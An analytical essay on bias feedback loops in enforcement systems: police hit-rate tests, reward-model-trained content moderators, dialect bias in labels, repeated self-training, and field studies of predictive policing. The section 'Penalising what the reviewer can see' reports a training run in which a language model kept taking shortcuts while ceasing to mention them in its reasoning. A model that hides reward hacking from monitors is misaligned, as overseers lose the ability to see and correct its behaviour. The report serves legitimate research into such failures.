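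The economists Knowles, Persico and Todd applied this reasoning to car searches in 2001. In their model, unprejudiced officers want only successful searches, and drivers carry less contraband when they expect to be searched. Officers search the group with the higher hit rate more often, and its members respond by carrying less, until the two groups' hit rates are equal. A lasting difference then indicates prejudice against the group with the lower rate. But hit rates can be equal even when officers search one group far more often than the other.

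The main objection, known as infra-marginality, is that the test compares average hit rates, while prejudice would show up in the borderline cases. Suppose officers search every driver who they think has at least a 20 per cent chance of carrying drugs. In one group, all the drivers above that threshold have a 25 per cent chance. In the other, half have a 25 per cent chance and half have a 75 per cent chance. The hit rates are then 25 and 50 per cent, so the test indicates prejudice even though the officers used the same threshold for both groups.

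Comparing averages can also miss real prejudice. Officers might search members of the second group when the chance of finding something is only 10 per cent. If half of those searched have a 10 per cent chance and half have a 40 per cent chance, the average is 25 per cent, the same as in the first group. Comparing the borderline drivers in each group would reveal the double standard, but outsiders can rarely identify them, because an officer may have relied on something unrecorded, such as a driver's manner.

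Knowles, Persico and Todd could reply that drivers would not keep a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband for long, because people who are sure to be searched would stop carrying it. If deterrence is strong, the average and borderline cases are then the same. As with Harcourt's ratchet, the conclusion depends on how people respond to enforcement, which nobody has measured well.

Jung and colleagues also assume that people respond to incentives, but they reach a different standard. In one version of their model, police maximise successful inspections while a court sets the standard of proof to minimise crime. The court's best rule gives both groups the same rates of wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal among the people inspected. If the court convicted members of a high-crime group on weaker evidence, those members would gain less by staying innocent, since they can't change their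 group. The result is theoretical, with no data on real courts, but it shows that minimising crime can require a different rule from making verdicts accurate.

Every version of the hit-rate test relies on the assumption that recorded hits are real violations and that officers record hits equally well everywhere. In the two-place example, the hit rates are 18 per cent in A and 22.5 per cent in B. Under the test, the lower rate would be a sign that police were too eager to search in A, even though A has more violations. Applied to the postal audits, the test would suggest that the IRS was too lenient towards people who don't answer their mail.

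## Rewards learned from earlier decisions

Some goals are too hard to write down as a formula. Arrests and unpaid tax are easy to count, but no formula separates a threat from a joke, so a platform that wants to automate moderation has to train a model on people's decisions. One way is to train a reward model on human judgements, then use it to score another model's decisions while that model is being trained. Chatbot developers routinely use reward models, and a moderation team, a fraud office or a police force could train a system the same way.

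### From verdict to reward and back

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, describe the usual method for chatbots. Annotators read a prompt and two possible answers, and mark the answer they prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and training pushes the preferred answer's number above the other's. In the most common version, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers answer 1 is

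1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

Suppose a platform's reviewers decide which posts to remove, and a reward model learns to predict which decision a reviewer would endorse for a given post. The platform then trains a second model, the moderator, which proposes "keep" or "remove" for millions of posts, with the reward model scoring each proposal in place of a person. Once in use, the moderator removes the clearest cases itself and passes doubtful ones to reviewers with a recommendation. The reviewers' verdicts become training data for the next reward model.

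In this loop, unlike in the urn, the screen's recommendation can change a reviewer's verdict. Every incident recorded in the urn had really happened, and the trouble was that nobody looked in the other district. But if a reviewer removes a harmless post because the screen recommends removal, the file gains a violation that never took place. Reviewing every post wouldn't prevent these false violations as long as the reviewers kept seeing the recommendation.

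Some verdicts might not involve a reviewer. A platform could treat every removal that nobody appeals as correct, much as the IRS counts an unanswered audit letter as noncompliance. People who rarely appeal would then seem to break the rules often.

### How much bias carries over

A simple recurrence shows how such a loop could behave. It is an illustration, not a model fitted to any platform. Let b be the system's bias, measured as the extra percentage points of harmless posts that it removes in one dialect compared with another. Then

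b in the next round = a · b in this round + c

where a is the fraction of the present bias that carries over through the verdicts and c is the new bias that each round adds. If a is between 0 and 1, the bias settles at c/(1 − a). The table starts with no bias and sets c at 2 points.

| Carried-over fraction a | Bias after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
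| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8.2 | 17.6 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 9.0 | 25.7 | 40 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 40 | no limit |

When a is 1 or more, the formula's bias never levels off. At a = 1.1, it would pass 100 points in the nineteenth round, although a real gap between two percentages cannot exceed 100.

The long-run bias is very sensitive to a when a is close to 1. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the long-run bias from 4 points to 4.4, while raising a from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it from 20 points to 40. If a is below 1, the starting bias doesn't affect the long-run bias. With an a of 0.9, a system that starts with a bias of 40 points falls to 20, so this loop can sustain a large bias without being path-dependent. If a is exactly 1 and c is zero, the system keeps its starting bias, just as the urn with equal offence rates keeps its starting share on average.

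In practice a depends largely on how often reviewers defer to the machine. Suppose they accept its recommendation on a share s of posts and judge the rest independently, with a bias h of their own. If training adds a further error e, then

b in the next round = s · b in this round + (1 − s) · h + e

The carried-over fraction a is now s, and the bias settles at h + e/(1 − s). If independent reviewers treat the dialects alike and e is 2 points, the system's bias settles at 4 points when reviewers accept half the recommendations and 20 when they accept nine in ten. If the reviewers themselves have a bias of 3 points, these figures rise to 7 and 23. Independent verdicts therefore limit how much training errors grow, but they don't remove the reviewers' own bias.

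A platform could reduce s by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has decided. Rotterdam similarly didn't tell investigators in its 2017 test which welfare recipients the model had picked. Short deadlines probably raise s, because accepting the recommendation is quicker than thinking about a difficult post. A value of a above 1 is also possible. If a recommendation to remove one post leads reviewers to search the writer's older posts for more violations, a small bias in the recommendations could produce a larger one in the verdicts.

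### Dialect and the people who label

Research on moderation provides evidence about h, the bias people bring to the labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowd workers had labelled and researchers widely used to train detectors. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to call it offensive in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the larger one (0.35). Part of the 0.42 correlation may arise because researchers gathered the smaller collection using a list of hate-speech terms, some of which are harmless between friends.

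When Sap and colleagues trained a detector on the smaller collection, it flagged 46.3 per cent of the African American English tweets that workers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent for white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3 per cent against 87.5. Both results can hold only if workers had labelled at least 87 per cent of the African American English tweets offensive, in which case a detector that flags nearly all of them will usually match the labels. A platform that monitored only accuracy would have concluded that the detector worked better on African American English and missed the higher rate of false flags.

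The bias also appeared when the researchers ran their detectors on other tweets. Tweets in African American English were more than twice as likely as white-aligned ones to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive". In a separate sample of users who had stated their race, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled offensive as tweets by white users. These comparisons assume that the average tweet is equally offensive in both dialects, which the researchers acknowledge they did not show.

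A small experiment in the same study found that a note beside a post can change how people judge it. Five workers rated each of 1,351 tweets on whether it could offend anyone, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. Their average for African American English tweets was 0.55. Another set of workers saw a note about the tweet's dialect and were told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race, and their average was 0.44. Some of them may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The note also described the writer and didn't recommend a verdict, so the experiment makes it more plausible that people defer to a machine's score but doesn't measure how often they do.

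### What the reward model adds

A reward model can add errors of its own, which belong in e. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models intended for chatbots, not for moderation. They used grammar and spelling rules to convert 1,843 prompts, each with a pair of answers, from mainstream English to African American Language, their preferred name for the dialect. They then checked whether each model still gave the better answer the higher score. All 17 models did worse on the converted text, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred the answer that gave away the number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

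Whether reward models penalise the dialect itself is less clear. All 17 gave higher scores to the mainstream version of the converted texts. But on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. The conversion rules may explain the discrepancy. Speakers of the dialect had rated text converted by some of these rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have given lower scores to awkward writing. The pairs written by people are also limited as evidence because they lacked the prompts that reward models normally receive.

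The effect of a similar 4-point loss in a moderation system would depend on the kind of mistakes the system made. Removing harmless posts and leaving up abusive ones would both reduce accuracy, but only an excess of wrongful removals would raise b. To tell whether b had risen, a platform would have to count the two kinds of mistake separately for each dialect.

### Training on the last model's labels

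None of those experiments ran for more than one round. The next experiments repeated the training, using images, biographies and other text, but no authority or platform acted on the results. They test how errors accumulate when a model learns from its predecessor's labels, as a model in a moderation system would, but they do not include the reviewers.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a dataset that grows every round by m examples with human labels and k examples with labels from the current model. They proved that if each new model is at most δ more biased than the data it learned from, and δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the bias it adds to the original human labels can never exceed

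((m + k)/m) · δ

The limit is twice δ if the model supplies half of the new labels, and five times δ if it supplies 80 per cent. The multiplier is 1/(1 − s), as in the moderation example, but here s is the model's share of new labels instead of the reviewers' rate of deference. Old labels stay in the dataset, which slows the process but doesn't change the limit.

The size of δ depends on what the model does with ambiguous cases. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that always gives the most likely answer will label them all nurses, while one that labels a random two-thirds of them nurses preserves the original proportion and keeps the loop stable.

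The same choice arises in content moderation. If reviewers remove 60 per cent of a certain kind of tasteless joke, a model that follows the majority will remove them all. The next model then learns from records that no longer show the reviewers' disagreement. Removing a random 60 per cent would preserve the proportion, but it would delete one user's joke and leave up an identical one by chance, which few users would accept as fair.

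The experiments with real datasets gave very different results. In one, half the images showed dogs, and the model's tendency to answer "dog" grew by only 0.8 per cent over 90 rounds, even with the model supplying 80 per cent of new labels. In another, the researchers selected activities, such as cooking, in which most of the people in the original photographs were female. The labels described 70 per cent of these people as female, but the first model called 90 per cent of them female. After 16 rounds the figure was 97 per cent when the model supplied 80 per cent of new labels, and 95 per cent when it supplied half. Ordinary training therefore caused an increase of 20 percentage points before feedback began, and feedback added at most seven more. Over the same rounds, the labels for activities in which men were more common shifted towards men.

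A third experiment used a language model to complete sentences, and some of the completions were toxic. When the model always searched for the most likely wording, the share of toxic completions fell from 14.5 to 11.5 per cent over 13 rounds, although 23 per cent of the original text was toxic. The first model was already less toxic than its data, and feedback widened the gap in later models. Similarly, a moderation loop that starts out too lenient towards a group could become even more lenient.

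In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a series of image classifiers, each entirely on labels produced by the one before it (a = 1 in the recurrence). One task was to tell whether a digit was below five, using images of handwritten digits or house numbers coloured to create two artificial groups. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15 per cent over 40 generations, and on the house numbers the difference in error rates between the groups rose by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a harder task, telling men from women in photographs of faces, accuracy fell from 57 per cent to the level of guessing within ten generations. Using original data for half of each training set greatly slowed the decline.

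Wyllie and colleagues also measured each classifier against the labels produced by the previous one. On that test, the classifiers were nearly 100 per cent accurate and showed no difference between the groups. Their errors didn't show up because the labels treated as correct contained the same errors. Meta tests new moderation systems against its most experienced reviewers, which avoids this problem only to the extent that those reviewers decide without the older system's help.

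A model's growing bias can also go unnoticed when its scores on a standard test improve. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had a small language model continue the opening words of real biographies, trained it on the results and repeated this five times. Their main bias score, which measured how unevenly the model recognised men's and women's professions, rose from 13.2 to 19.4. Meanwhile, perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6.

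The improvement in perplexity means little, because the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, which the model had made more predictable. By the fifth round, the model's score on a general knowledge test had also dropped from 42 to 32 per cent, which was an obvious warning sign. But the bias showed up earlier. After one round, the bias score had already reached 15.8, while the knowledge score had barely moved.

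The bias didn't always keep growing. When Proskurina and colleagues had the model write whole biographies from a few examples, its bias score rose to 18.8 in the second round and was back at 13.5 by the fifth. Over the same five rounds, the model's accuracy at recognising professions fell from 80 to 72 per cent. The gap may have narrowed partly because the model had become less accurate for everyone. A narrowing gap between groups therefore doesn't prove that a feedback loop has corrected itself.

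### When another AI gives the verdicts

Asking a different AI for a second opinion helps with the problem of deferential reviewers only if the two systems make different mistakes. If both learned from the same file of past removals, the second will often confirm the first one's errors, and s could be close to 1 even though neither has access to the other's answers.

The choice of AI reviewer also affects who gets protection. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a study of hate-speech classifiers built on language models, cites audits in which systems labelled identical content differently, with the disagreements concentrated around particular social identities. It argues that a classifier that requires more evidence for abuse of women than for abuse of a religious group will distort both enforcement and any count of how much hate each group receives. A platform that changed its supplier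 could then record a fall in misogyny even if users' posts had not changed.

Instructions can shift the verdicts too. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had language models judge whether content was harmful while adopting personas with different political leanings. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the persona's leaning affected how readily a model called content harmful. Personas tended to agree more with others of the same ideology and less with those of the opposing one, especially in larger models. A panel of AI reviewers with similar instructions could therefore agree almost unanimously and still share a slant.

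*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that AI moderators struggled with subtle hate speech, implicit racial and gender bias, and categories with few training examples. It recommends putting humans first and developing moderation tools together with marginalised communities. The second recommendation is more useful, given what Sap and colleagues found about human labels. In their experiment, three-quarters of the workers who judged African American English tweets described themselves as white. Adding more reviewers from the same pool would make the average verdict more precise but would not bring h closer to zero.

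### Penalising what the reviewer can see

A learned reward can also go wrong when it responds to visible signs of misconduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning a language model wrote before answering. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in that reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

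The penalty did not reduce the shortcuts, but it appears to have eliminated mentions of them in the reasoning. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, these mentions stayed roughly constant.

A moderation system could have the same problem for a different reason, because the people it penalises can change how they write. If it removes posts that contain certain slurs, some users will stop being abusive and others will switch to coded spellings. Recorded violations fall in both cases. A reward model trained on verdicts from reviewers who don't recognise the new spellings would score the system highly for leaving the abuse up.

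## What has been measured in deployed police systems

The simulations of Oakland and Baltimore relied on assumptions about how officers respond to a prediction and what they record once they arrive. Field studies can measure both. Most of these studies were of PredPol, which American police departments have largely abandoned.

According to a 2023 WIRED report by Dell Cameron and Dhruv Mehrotra, partly reposted by TGN's Newsletter, the Los Angeles police worked with researchers to develop PredPol. In 2019 the department's inspector general found it unclear whether the software had any effect on crime, and in 2020 the department dropped it, citing budget costs. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing* (2023) quotes the WIRED report as saying that SoundThinking,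 which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, was acquiring Geolitica's staff, patents and customers. SoundThinking intended to move those customers to its own "patrol management" software, so some departments may still be following predictions from a product with a different name.

In 2021, The Markup contacted the 38 departments whose PredPol predictions it had analysed. Thirteen replied, and 11 of those had stopped using the software. The police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they didn't need to pay for software to identify a shoplifting problem at a particular shopping plaza.

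Some newer tools pick out vehicles instead of places. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a US Border Patrol program that reads number plates with a network of cameras, many hidden in roadside equipment. An algorithm flags vehicles with an unusual origin, destination or route. Agents pass some of these flags to local police, who look for a traffic violation as a reason to stop the car. In 2022, sheriff's deputies near San Antonio held a Houston man by the road for more than an hour after he made an overnight business trip to a town about 80 miles from the border. They found nothing, and one of them said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". A former agent said the program found contraband 85 per cent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official, from a different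 sector, knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone.

The Border Patrol also has units that search financial data for drivers to stop, as 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported in 2026. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes one case from that report. An analyst thought a man's financial activity resembled drug dealing and alerted the Montana Highway Patrol, which stopped him in May for an obstructed number plate. Police charged him with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

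The agency won't describe its methods, so outsiders can't tell whether these stops create a feedback loop. The algorithm may learn from the results of past stops, or it may only apply criteria that agents wrote. Researchers can't use local police reports to count how many flagged drivers had done nothing wrong, because officers sometimes conceal that a stop began with a federal tip. Even the Montana arrest is weak evidence that the financial data predicted anything, since police who thoroughly searched drivers at random would also find some marijuana.

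### Algorithm against analyst in Los Angeles

Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map marking 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day's map was chosen at random to be one drawn by PredPol's algorithm or one drawn by a police analyst, and the officers did not know which they had. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day, using 510 days in all.

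| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Arrests per 100 crimes in the boxes, Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| Arrests per 100 crimes in the boxes, North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Arrests per 100 crimes in the boxes, Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

(The arrest counts include an adjustment for North Hollywood, which had fewer algorithm days than analyst days.)

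The ethnic mix of arrests was nearly the same on analyst days and algorithm days. In Southwest, Black people made up 66 per cent of arrests among the three largest groups on analyst days and 67 per cent on algorithm days. In Foothill, Latinos made up 69 per cent on both kinds of day. A test across all three divisions gave a p-value of 0.70, so if the choice of map made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about 70 per cent of the time.

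Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, mainly because the algorithm had picked places with much more crime. Arrests per crime fell in Foothill and did not change significantly in the other two divisions. This is mild evidence against the worry that officers would make many drug arrests in the predicted boxes. When an officer discovers a drug offence, an arrest usually follows, so many such cases would have raised the ratio.

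The division-wide result on ethnicity is less reassuring than it looks, because the test mostly compares arrests made outside the boxes. The boxes accounted for only 3 per cent of arrests on analyst days and 6 per cent on algorithm days. Brantingham and his co-authors also tested the arrests inside the boxes and again found no significant difference (p = 0.40), but there were fewer than 500 of them. In Southwest, Black people made up 70 per cent of box arrests on analyst days and 76 per cent on algorithm days. With so few arrests, a rough 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from 4 points lower to 17 points higher on algorithm days, so the trial could have missed a substantial increase.

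A larger trial with the same design would still not show whether the patrols were fair. If the analysts were already sending too many officers to Black neighbourhoods and the algorithm did the same, the two maps would produce similar arrests. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether arrests in Los Angeles were already biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

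The trial also provides little evidence about feedback. It lasted 239 days in the division where it ran longest, and officers patrolled the same streets with both kinds of map. The analyst and the algorithm could both use what officers had recorded on earlier days, whichever map was in use, so a feedback loop could have shifted both maps together without creating a difference between them. The algorithm also used crimes that victims usually report themselves, and Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be justified for a system that uses arrests, or offences that police can choose to ignore.

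The Markup points out that PredPol's founders ran this research and so had an interest in the result. Anyone can check the arithmetic from the published counts, so that interest matters more for the choice of benchmark, because "no worse than our analysts" is easier to meet than "fair". Another 2018 study, led by one of the founders, estimated how PredPol would have distributed patrols in Indianapolis. According to The Markup, Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the disparity with some loss of accuracy. The company did not adopt it, and its chief executive said the change would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

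### What patrols do to the records

To find out whether predictions change what police record, a researcher needs places that the software chose but that officers weren't told about. Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) found some in an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million residents, where PredPol marked 24 boxes in each district for every shift. In November 2019, the police added home and commercial burglaries to the offences behind the daytime predictions. Officers then received boxes based on the longer list, but the software kept calculating boxes based on the original list in the background.

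A box that ranked highly on the old list was therefore a patrol priority before the change, but afterwards only if it also ranked highly on the new list. Jabri compared the two situations over about nine months, adjusting for the overlap between the lists, each box's permanent characteristics and its recent crime. The official in charge of the software said that the timing of the change was essentially random, and nothing on patrol officers' maps indicated the change.

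| Recorded per 1,000 boxes per shift | Average in PredPol boxes | Effect of giving officers the box | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.3 | −2.9 | −5.8 to 0.0 |
| Calls reporting shots fired | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 to +1.1 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 to +1.6 |

Serious crime fell by around 30 per cent. It also fell when Jabri included the eight boxes surrounding each target, so offenders don't seem to have moved nearby. The increase in traffic incidents is only suggestive because its interval includes zero.

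These effects have opposite signs because the incidents are recorded differently. Owners usually report a stolen car whether or not an officer was nearby, so a patrol mainly lowers that count by deterring thieves. Most traffic violations are recorded only when an officer acts on them, so a patrol raises the count. A feedback loop based only on car thefts would therefore tend to correct itself, while one based only on traffic incidents would reinforce itself.

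In this jurisdiction, the predictions used serious crimes and shots-fired calls but not traffic incidents. Shots-fired calls rose, perhaps because officers heard gunfire themselves or because residents were more willing to call when police were nearby, and this part of the feedback loop reinforced itself. But serious crime fell by about five times as much, so the loop as a whole probably corrected itself during these months.

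A system close to lock-in would have kept returning to the same few places. Over the nine months, the old list picked 1,924 different boxes for day shifts. Nearly half of them appeared on fewer than six days, and only about 6 per cent appeared on more than 100. This is consistent with a system that was not close to lock-in, but ordinary fluctuations in crime would also move the boxes around. The 6 per cent also amounts to more than 100 boxes, each of which the software chose on over a third of days.

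A self-correcting loop can still mislead the police. If patrols prevent thefts in a box, the records understate how many would occur there without patrols. The software may then move officers elsewhere, and the thefts may return.

As crime fell, arrests of white people for serious violent crime also fell in the patrolled boxes, but arrests of Black people showed no comparable fall. The evidence for this racial difference was only suggestive within the boxes (p = 0.085) but stronger when Jabri included the surrounding boxes (p = 0.019). Traffic arrests of Black people appeared to rise, with no clear change for white people. Arrests for burglary and vehicle theft showed no clear racial difference.

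These findings are compatible with those of the Los Angeles trial. Jabri compared places where officers received the prediction with similar places where they did not, while the trial compared two maps that both directed patrols. If directed patrols widen racial gaps no matter who draws the map, Jabri's method would detect the effect but the trial would not.

The main weakness of Jabri's study is that the jurisdiction did not track its patrol cars. Jabri knew where the software told officers to go, and took the rise in shots-fired calls as a sign that they went there. The results also come from a single jurisdiction, and the estimated effect on serious crime is only just distinguishable from zero. As a check, Jabri compared boxes that narrowly made the list with others that narrowly missed it, and found a larger fall of about five serious crimes per 1,000 boxes. Because PredPol did not release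 its risk scores, Jabri used a neural network to reconstruct them for this check, and the network correctly identified whether a box was on the list 92 per cent of the time.

### Pittsburgh's quieter patrols

Pittsburgh provides better data on patrols. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports a year-long experiment with the city's police that began in November 2017. Each week, officers received 36 cells to patrol, each 500 feet square. Half were "chronic" hot spots, with the most serious violent crime over the previous year. The other half were "temporary" hot spots, where a neural network predicted a flare-up from recent crimes and emergency calls.

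The researchers divided each of the city's six police zones in two. Each week, they gave the police the predicted cells for one half of each zone and withheld the predictions for the other half as a comparison. The halves swapped roles every week. Over the year, patrolled cells had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than the comparison cells, a reduction of 25.3 per cent. There were also 25 fewer Black and other non-white victims. Foot patrols had a significant effect, but car patrols made no detectable difference.

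Nineteen of the 24 crimes prevented were in the chronic cells, which the researchers chose by averaging a year of past crimes rather than by using the neural network. The network's cells spread patrols more widely, covering 9 per cent of the city over the year, compared with 1.8 per cent for the chronic cells.

Of the four arrests during the patrols, two were for minor drug offences and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. Pittsburgh's policy was for officers on these patrols to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, while officers in Jabri's jurisdiction were told to patrol the boxes as they normally would. This difference may help explain why traffic arrests appeared to rise in Jabri's jurisdiction and the Pittsburgh patrols produced hardly any arrests. If so, whether a loop reinforces itself depends on what officers do in a box as well as on which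 offences the model learns from.

Feedback had very little chance to develop in the experiment. No cell received patrols two weeks running, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues chose violent crime as the target partly because records of it depend less on police presence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a department can prevent crime without a runaway loop than of how such loops behave. The number of crimes is also small, and the arrest count excludes stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

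### Where the predictions fell and where officers went

The Markup analyzed PredPol in ordinary use, whereas trials cover a few places under close supervision. It used 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties between February 2018 and January 2021, which Gizmodo had found on an unsecured server. The reporters added up the predictions for each census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and compared the totals with data on race and income.

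In 32 of the 38 places, the most-targeted 5 per cent of block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. They had a higher proportion of white residents in only eight. In one neighbourhood of 1,810 people in Jacksonville, Texas, PredPol made 12,187 predictions of assault or vehicle burglary in under two years, about 19 a day. The company said the Jacksonville police had set up too many shifts, which produced repeat predictions.

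Across all block groups, the pattern was weaker. In the median jurisdiction, the number of predictions had a correlation of 0.16 with the Black share of residents and −0.26 with the white share. This may be partly because block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes. In Farmers Branch, Texas, for example, many predictions were for shopping-centre car parks, but the analysis counted them towards the wealthier, whiter neighbourhoods around them.

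PredPol's chief executive attributed the pattern to residents of the targeted areas reporting more crime. The Markup couldn't test this, because it had no measure of crime independent of the police and couldn't check whether the predicted crimes took place. Its figures therefore show who lived in the targeted areas, but not how much of the pattern came from biased records.

PredPol told its customers to leave out offences that officers can enforce selectively, but some departments ignored this advice. The software made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey, so the company's defence that it did not predict drug crime doesn't hold for every place that used the product.

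It is much less clear whether officers acted on the predictions. The Markup asked the departments for PredPol's logs of officers' visits to the boxes, and nearly all refused or no longer had them. In the records from Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to less than 2 per cent of predictions, though the logs may be incomplete. The inspector general in Los Angeles found that officers spent under a minute at most predicted locations and more than an hour at some. If patrols mostly ignore the predictions, the software can't create a feedback loop, even if the predictions are biased.

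Eleven departments supplied arrest records. In all of them, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the rest of the jurisdiction, but the arrest rate in a predicted area was about the same on days with and without a prediction. This could mean that PredPol had no effect on arrests, but it could equally mean that officers rarely followed the predictions or that they visited these areas every day anyway.

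Phone data can fill part of this gap by showing where officers spend their time. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues used anonymous location records from 2017 for 21 large American cities. They identified 9,833 probable patrol officers by looking for phones that regularly went from a home to a police station, around the city, back to the station and home again. They then added up the hours these officers spent in each neighbourhood.

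Within a city, officers spent about 5 per cent more time in a neighbourhood for every 10-percentage-point increase in the Black share of its residents. Differences in population, education, income, census response rates and homicides accounted for about a third of this. The causes varied greatly between cities. In Charlotte, social and economic differences explained almost all of the gap between neighbourhoods, while in Austin race explained a good deal that they did not.

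Six of the cities also published the locations of arrests. After adjusting for the same factors, Chen and colleagues attributed 57 per cent of the additional arrests in more heavily Black neighbourhoods to the extra time officers spent there, and the other 43 per cent to more arrests per hour of police presence. A model trained on arrests in these cities would therefore partly learn where officers had spent their time.

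The study is descriptive, though, and did not examine any algorithm. Officers may spend more time in a neighbourhood because its residents call them more often, and homicides are only a rough measure of that demand. Chen and colleagues make no claim about whether the extra time amounts to over-policing. They infer who is a police officer from phone movements. Their officer counts closely match official figures for the size of each city's force, but their estimates of officers per resident match much less closely.

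### The link nobody followed

The best-measured part of the feedback loop is how patrols affect new records, which both Jabri and the Pittsburgh researchers studied. How predictions affect patrols is poorly documented outside the trials in Los Angeles and Pittsburgh, where researchers tracked how long or how often officers visited the predicted places.

None of these studies measured how the records produced by patrols altered later predictions, and none followed a complete feedback loop over several years. The Markup's archive comes closest, with nearly three years of predictions for some places. But the reporters added up each area's predictions over the whole period, so their results don't show whether PredPol concentrated on fewer areas over time. Researchers could look for that trend in the same files, but to attribute any trend to feedback, they would also need to know where officers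 had gone and how crime had changed.

A direct test would have to assign whole districts to different methods for years, instead of alternating them by day or week, so that one method's records did not enter the other's predictions. Each district would need its own model, trained only on local records. The police would have to log where patrols went and mark whether each incident was discovered by an officer or reported by the public. Periodic surveys of crime victims could then show whether the predictions tracked crime or the patrols' records, at least for offences that have victims.

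## Random checks, reweighting and their limits

A police force that logs where its patrols go can start correcting its records without waiting years for the results of a field trial. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that patrols discover. If 90 per cent of patrols go to district A and 10 per cent to district B, the force discards 90 per cent of the incidents they discover in A and 10 per cent of those they discover in B.

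Suppose a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of discovering an incident in either district. Out of 1,000 patrols, the 900 in A find 90 incidents and the 100 in B find ten. The force then discards 90 per cent of the incidents from A and 10 per cent of those from B, which leaves nine new records for each district, as equal offending should. If the rate in B were 11 per cent, the force would keep 9 records from A and 9.9 from B on average, which matches the ratio of the two rates. The discards also stop B from ending up with every patrol, which is what happens in the uncorrected urn.

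The correction also works for other splits. If x is A's share of the file and patrols follow the file, the chance that the next patrol adds a record is

A: x · λ_A · (1 − x)
B: (1 − x) · λ_B · x

where the factors are the chances of visiting the district, discovering an incident and keeping it. Both lines contain x(1 − x), so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B whatever the file looks like, and they gradually dilute an old bias. With equal offending, a file that starts with 60 and 40 records typically gives A about 51 per cent by the time it holds 1,000.

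The drawback is that this wastes data. In the example, the force keeps only 18 of its 100 discoveries, and it would keep about two if 99 per cent of patrols went to A.

### Weighting instead of discarding

Inverse-probability weighting avoids the waste by keeping every record and weighting it by the inverse of the chance that the force would observe the incident. Each discovery in A counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and each one in B as 1/0.1, or 10, so the 90 incidents in A and the ten in B both add up to 100. Horvitz and Thompson introduced this estimator in 1952 for surveys that are more likely to sample some people than others, and Ensign and colleagues describe their method of discarding records as a variant of it.

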